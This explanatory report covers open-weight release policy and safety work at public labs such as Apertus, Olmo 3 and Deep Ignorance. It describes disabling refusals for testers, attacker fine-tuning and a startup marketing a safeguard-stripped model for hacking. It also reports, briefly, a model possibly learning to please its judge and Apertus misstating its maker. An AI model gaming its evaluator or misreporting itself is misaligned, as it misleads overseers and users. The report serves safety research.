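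*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness makes AI safer by exposing its flaws, and that open models help defenders respond to cyberattacks. It also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying against open competitors. Those companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of open models, and developers of open models have one to play it down, so the danger can't be judged from either side's motives.

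The main argument for withholding weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published, whereas a developer who waits can still publish them later. Bengio and colleagues also note that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they think waiting for it before acting could be a serious mistake.

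Waiting also has drawbacks, since researchers and small organisations have to do without the model, and a competitor may publish a similar one anyway. For a weak model, the benefits of release can easily outweigh the added risk. The argument for withholding is strongest for the few models that would help attackers much more than anything already public does, but researchers and defenders also want these models most.

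### Release conditions for Apertus 1.5

Many release conditions can make a model safer for honest users, even if attackers ignore them. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group first. One month before publishing Apertus 1.5, the team gave the weights to 15 organisations, where about 50 engineers and other experts checked whether the models were ready to use. This was separate from the outside safety testing. One company found that a faulty setting let the larger model invent the results of tools it had called, and the team fixed it before release. After release, every operator would have had to install the correction.

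Anyone who downloads the final models from the project's Hugging Face pages has to accept an acceptable-use policy. This gated download records the agreement and lets the team send users updates. But Xu and colleagues don't describe any check on who downloads the models, so the gate is more useful for reaching honest operators than for stopping attackers.

The weights come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them. Someone who gets a copy from another site may therefore never see the policy. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions of a model. Stricter licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

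A model card describes a model's intended use, test results and known weaknesses. Businesses need this information because they may otherwise assume the developer tested the model for their situation. The Apertus team publishes usage instructions in its model cards and a long list of limitations in its technical report, including over-refusal and frequent factual errors. It also publishes a summary of the training data that follows the European Commission's template. Tse and colleagues recommend that model cards also disclose whether safety monitoring covers a model's reasoning or only its final answer.

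Operators and members of the public also need somewhere to report problems. Apertus has a channel for data-protection requests, but the report's chapter on release and governance does not describe one for reporting misuse or dangerous answers. The team could set up a public address for such reports with little effort, and could use its list of registered downloaders to warn operators about a serious fault.

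The team also published the base models and copies from several stages of fine-tuning. These are valuable to researchers, but many were saved before most of the refusal training. A developer planning a fully open release therefore has to judge the risk of the least restricted copy.

Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, not its safety training. The larger model scored 56.7% on WMDP, compared with 57.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, which was already public. By that measure, its marginal risk is small. But the score had risen 1.8 points since Apertus 1.0, and this defence will weaken if later versions keep improving.

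### The 2026 framework and what developers do

When Özcan and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025, developers had no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Meta had released its most capable open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published a framework for moderating requests but none for testing for dangerous abilities.

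The Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai tried to fill this gap in November 2026 with the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk that remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified copies | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with further protection | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer a hosted version while deciding |
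| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Tse and colleagues say that developers should test what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning a model before they release it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The Apertus team disabled refusals, but its published account of the tests doesn't mention training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. Skipping such training is easier to justify for a weak model than for one near the frontier, and the framework covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach the frontier.

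The framework is less precise about where the zones begin. Developers have to weigh the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could cope with the harm. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining these factors, and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They refer to a companion framework for specific red lines, but a voluntary framework can't stop a developer from classifying its own model as green.

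The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings because of its potential for misuse. It then widened access and offered a hosted version, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The following month, a startup launched a version without many of the usual safeguards and advertised it for offensive hacking, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The staged release gave Z.ai's partners time to examine the model and prepare, but Z.ai couldn't control what people did with the weights after publishing them.

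## What academic and public laboratories can afford compared with companies

A company can pay for filtering, refusal training and testing out of its revenue, while a university depends on grants and often on computers shared with other scientists.

Non-commercial developers also differ greatly in computing resources. The Allen Institute for AI had 1,024 H100 processors dedicated to Olmo 3. The Apertus project received 9 million processor-hours on Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer. Xu and colleagues report that the logged pretraining runs for Apertus 1.5 used about 2 million of them. Each model in EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance study took about 15,600 processor-hours.

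None of these totals shows how much a developer spent on safety. The table compares four projects and marks information missing from the public record as unknown.

| Project | Compute for safety | Safety staff or testers | Safety data and source | Outside testing | Languages in safety tests | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (ETH Zurich and EPFL) | 256 processor-hours for charter training; rest unknown | A team of unknown size | About 16,000 refusal examples, mostly rewritten from an Nvidia dataset | A security company and two government bodies | 5 by hand, 7 in a toxicity test | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and charter, but not the criteria for manual tests |
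| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Unknown | Unknown | About 90,000 examples for the 7B Think model's SFT, from three public datasets | Unknown | English | Weights, data, code and checkpoints |
| Deep Ignorance (EleutherAI) | 2,880 processor-hours for the filter | Unknown | 198,184 documents to train the classifier, many rewritten from scientific papers | Other researchers, after release | English | Weights and method, but not the removed documents |
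| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | SecureBio, for biology | Unknown | Weights, model card and worst-case study, but not the training data or the filter's threshold |

OpenAI's row has the most gaps. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took, which makes it hard to tell why one filter succeeds and another fails.

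In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, which gives some indication of the scale of its safety work. A million dollars is more than a third of the estimated $2.75 million cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model, so few universities could afford to run such an attack in full.

### A budget for a small laboratory

A small laboratory may want to filter its training data, teach its model to refuse, and test the result before publishing the weights. The Deep Ignorance filter would cost $5,760 to build and run at $2 an hour for an H100 processor, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed when they estimated the cost of Olmo 3. A laboratory renting processors today might pay more.

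The other quantities and wages in this budget are invented.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 2,880 processor-hours | $5,760 |
| Refusal data | 100 processor-hours to write 100,000 answers, 200 hours of human checking at $40 | $8,200 |
| Judge models | 200 processor-hours, 50 hours to label 1,500 answers by hand at $40 | $2,400 |
| Expert testing | Three specialists for four weeks each, 480 hours at $150 | $72,000 |
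| Total | | $88,360 |

Expert testing makes up 81% of the total cost, and the filter less than 7%. The experts' share would still be 76% if processors cost twice as much, and 69% if the experts charged half as much. The laboratory can save money on refusal data by using a public dataset, but it can't reuse expert tests done on another model.

The budget leaves out the laboratory's own salaries and the cost of training the model. At the same $2 rate, one Deep Ignorance model costs about $31,200 to train. To compare two filters, the laboratory should train several models with each, because chance differences between runs can reverse the ranking. Three runs per filter would cost about $187,000, more than twice the safety budget. Expert testing is therefore the largest expense for a laboratory that releases one model, but one that studies filters will probably spend more on repeated training.

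### Where the gap is widest

Fine-tuning also takes many attempts. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the Olmo team tried four learning rates in the SFT stage, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that comparison cost about $74,000. After the first release, the team continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors, which cost about $226,000.

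The team saved money by developing its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also used cheaper experiments on answers without written reasoning to narrow down the preference data for the Think model. This is sensible, but a data mix that makes a direct-answer model safe may work less well for a model that reasons first. The Apertus team also saved money in online DPO by having the 70B model write eight answers to each request instead of the 12 that the 8B model wrote. Even so, the 70B run used 144 four-processor nodes for up to 12 hours, which would cost up to $14,000 at the Olmo price.

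Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon requires people who can tell whether a recipe would work. Two of the three outside testers of Apertus 1.5 belong to Switzerland's defence department, and Xu and colleagues do not report what their help cost. A university without such contacts might struggle to get the same tests, even if it could pay for them.

Public records can sometimes replace a specialist. To test whether Apertus would assist sexual abuse, the team used cases that other researchers had drawn from published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court. The cases describe clearly illegal conduct, and the test measures both whether the model refuses and how useful its answer would be to an abuser.

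When the team compared its tests with a list of AI risks from NIST, the American standards institute, it had no result to report for "human-AI configuration", a category that includes over-reliance and emotional attachment. The team had chosen a benchmark for this category but ran out of time to finish setting it up before the release.

Small languages are a problem for companies too, but public developers often support them as part of their mission. For Apertus 1.5, the team added 5,000 training translations for each of the six varieties of Romansh. In a human evaluation, the 8B model's score for translating German into one of them, Sursilvan, rose from 51.8 to 77.1. This is promising for 30,000 examples, most of which were made by machine-translating existing Romansh text. Safety data would be harder to make this way, because it requires a speaker who knows the language's slang and threats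 and can check that the refusals make sense.

After release, a developer still has to read user reports and fix faults. Users of Apertus 1.0 found that it broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. This had not shown up in the benchmarks, and the team then added an automatic check for repetitive text. The team found only after releasing Apertus 1.5 that faulty tokenizer settings had kept charter training out of the 70B model. Once the settings were corrected, charter training raised charter alignment by 2.4% with little effect on most other abilities.

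Other companies also host the model, and the team can't easily check their copies. The team measured the speed of the 70B model at five providers but could not compare the quality of the answers. Most of its benchmarks need the probabilities of particular answers, which several providers' interfaces don't return. Rate limits slowed the remaining tests. A provider could therefore change the model's behaviour through a wrong setting without the developers noticing.

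### What outsiders can learn from a fully open release

Companies that publish weights mostly keep their training data, filters and intermediate checkpoints private. Fully open projects publish them, so other researchers can find the stage where a safety problem appeared.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Cognizant tested 12 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They gave each checkpoint harmful requests from two benchmarks and had a Claude model judge the final answers.

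| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Instruct model was safest after SFT. Preference training then raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think models. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning lowered the rate, to below its SFT level for the Think model but not for the Instruct model. The Allen Institute's own HarmBench scores for the Instruct model had improved during preference training, so anyone relying on that test would have missed the problem. Latif and colleagues took only one answer per request, which makes small differences uncertain, but the rise from 4.8% to 9.8% is hard to dismiss.

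The Allen Institute had also published versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each on a different kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained on general chat gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of requests, more than the base model, while the version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause because the data and goals differed, but researchers can use it to choose specific datasets to examine.

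Alibaba's Qwen3 has no comparable set of checkpoints from successive training stages. Latif and colleagues instead compared four finished Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the change in the largest model was too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison can show whether reasoning has an effect, but not which stage of training produced it.

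Published checkpoints have exposed problems in Apertus too. The Idiap study of private records used them and found that the 8B model disclosed more data after preference training. The Apertus team has since set up a public website, Apertus Claritas, for studies of what happens inside its models, including studies that found nothing.

Open data also makes some experiments cheaper to repeat. The Olmo team released a 150-billion-token sample of its pretraining data for groups with less computing power. At the team's reported speed of 7,700 tokens per second on each processor, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the sample would take about 5,400 processor-hours and cost about $10,800. Training on the full 5.93 trillion tokens would cost about $428,000. A university could use the sample to compare data filters, although the results might not hold for the full training run.

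### Safety data written by other companies' models

Open projects still depend on models whose developers disclose much less. For Olmo 3 Think's preference data, the team took every preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when imitating the better one would no longer improve it.

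The data included 11,881 safety requests. The procedure treated the larger model's answer as better whether it refused or complied. Ettinger and colleagues describe filtering the preferred answers by topic and for mentions of other developers, but they don't mention checking that the answers were safe. Alibaba's decisions about what Qwen should refuse therefore influenced what Olmo learned to refuse.

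The larger model's answers were probably safer on average. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B gave unsafe answers to 52.8% of harmful requests with reasoning switched on, compared with 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But some pairs may have rewarded a harmful answer over a refusal, which could help explain why the Think model became less safe at this stage. Nobody has tested this explanation, although the public data makes a test possible.

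Apertus similarly relies on outside models, using one from OpenAI to rewrite refusals and Qwen to judge answers against the Swiss AI Charter. For charter training, the team also tried having the 8B model criticise its own answers. This gave a higher win rate on the charter, 73.2% compared with 67.4%, but lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. Apertus could therefore have done without the outside judge at this stage, with a modest loss in mathematics.

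A model can pick up unwanted behavior from borrowed data. Apertus 1.5 sometimes tells users that another company made it, although the team found no fine-tuning data that names another developer as the model's maker. Xu and colleagues suspect that text written by other models is the cause, and cite research showing that one model can pass on traits to another through data that doesn't mention those traits. A tendency to refuse too many or too few requests might spread in the same way.

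Latif and colleagues developed a method for making a reasoning model safer that needs only 30 training requests and no more processor memory than running the model. It makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has a judge score their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. This could suit a small laboratory, but if each copy answers each request once, the judge has to grade 900 answers at every step. The researchers have not shown that the total cost is lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

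Latif and colleagues also used the same commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, to score the answers during training and to measure the final improvement. The trained model may therefore have learned to give answers that Claude scores highly, as well as safer ones. They say the gains still need to be tested with an independent judge. If Anthropic withdraws that version of Claude, other researchers won't be able to repeat the measurement exactly.

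The terms for commercial models often forbid customers to use the output to train a competing model, and it isn't always clear how this applies to a university that publishes its model for anyone to use. If a model with such terms generated the answers in a dataset, a permissive licence on the dataset doesn't necessarily settle whether the university may train on it.

The Olmo team removed Think SFT examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. The Apertus team publishes a list of every dataset with its version and licence, and keeps the original licence on each part of its fine-tuning collection. It mostly generated new answers with open-weight models, whose licences tend to allow more than the terms of hosted services. Xu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that these measures are legally sufficient.

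### Sharing data, computers and testers

Shared datasets already save public laboratories a good deal of work. The safety datasets WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot were used for Olmo 3 and later supplied about 26,000 of the requests in Apertus 1.5's preference data. The WildGuard team planned to release WildGuardMix behind a user agreement because its harmful examples could help someone misuse a model. Such an agreement lets researchers use the data but offers little protection once somebody shares a copy.

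Sharing a dataset also spreads its mistakes. Projects that train a guard model on WildGuardMix risk teaching it to treat refusal wording as proof of safety. A corrected version would help all of them, but someone has to pay for the corrections, and a grant for building a dataset may end before users find its faults.

Public supercomputers have made fully open models possible. The Allen Institute used LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, for experiments on its first OLMo model, through a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC (*OLMo*, 2024). Apertus had a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, whose engineers helped tune the software and find faults. The engineers' help may matter as much as the processors, because a small research group rarely has specialists in running thousands of processors together.

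For about two weeks in the middle of the Apertus 1.5 project, another user needed all of Alps, the shared machine, so training could continue only on nights and weekends. The longest pretraining stage of the 70B model ran in 65 separate segments. Restarts, saving and stalls made that stage about 30% slower than its processing speed would suggest. These conditions leave a team less time to repeat a safety experiment or investigate a strange result before release.

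Government institutes can supply the expertise that is hardest to buy. AISI worked with EleutherAI on Deep Ignorance, and the Swiss bodies tested Apertus while the team could still have stopped its release. The Apertus team gave the testers copies of the model with refusals disabled so that they could examine its knowledge. None of the findings led the team to block the release. This shows that a public developer can get such testing, but a single model with limited abilities is weak evidence of how well the testing would work for a dangerous one.
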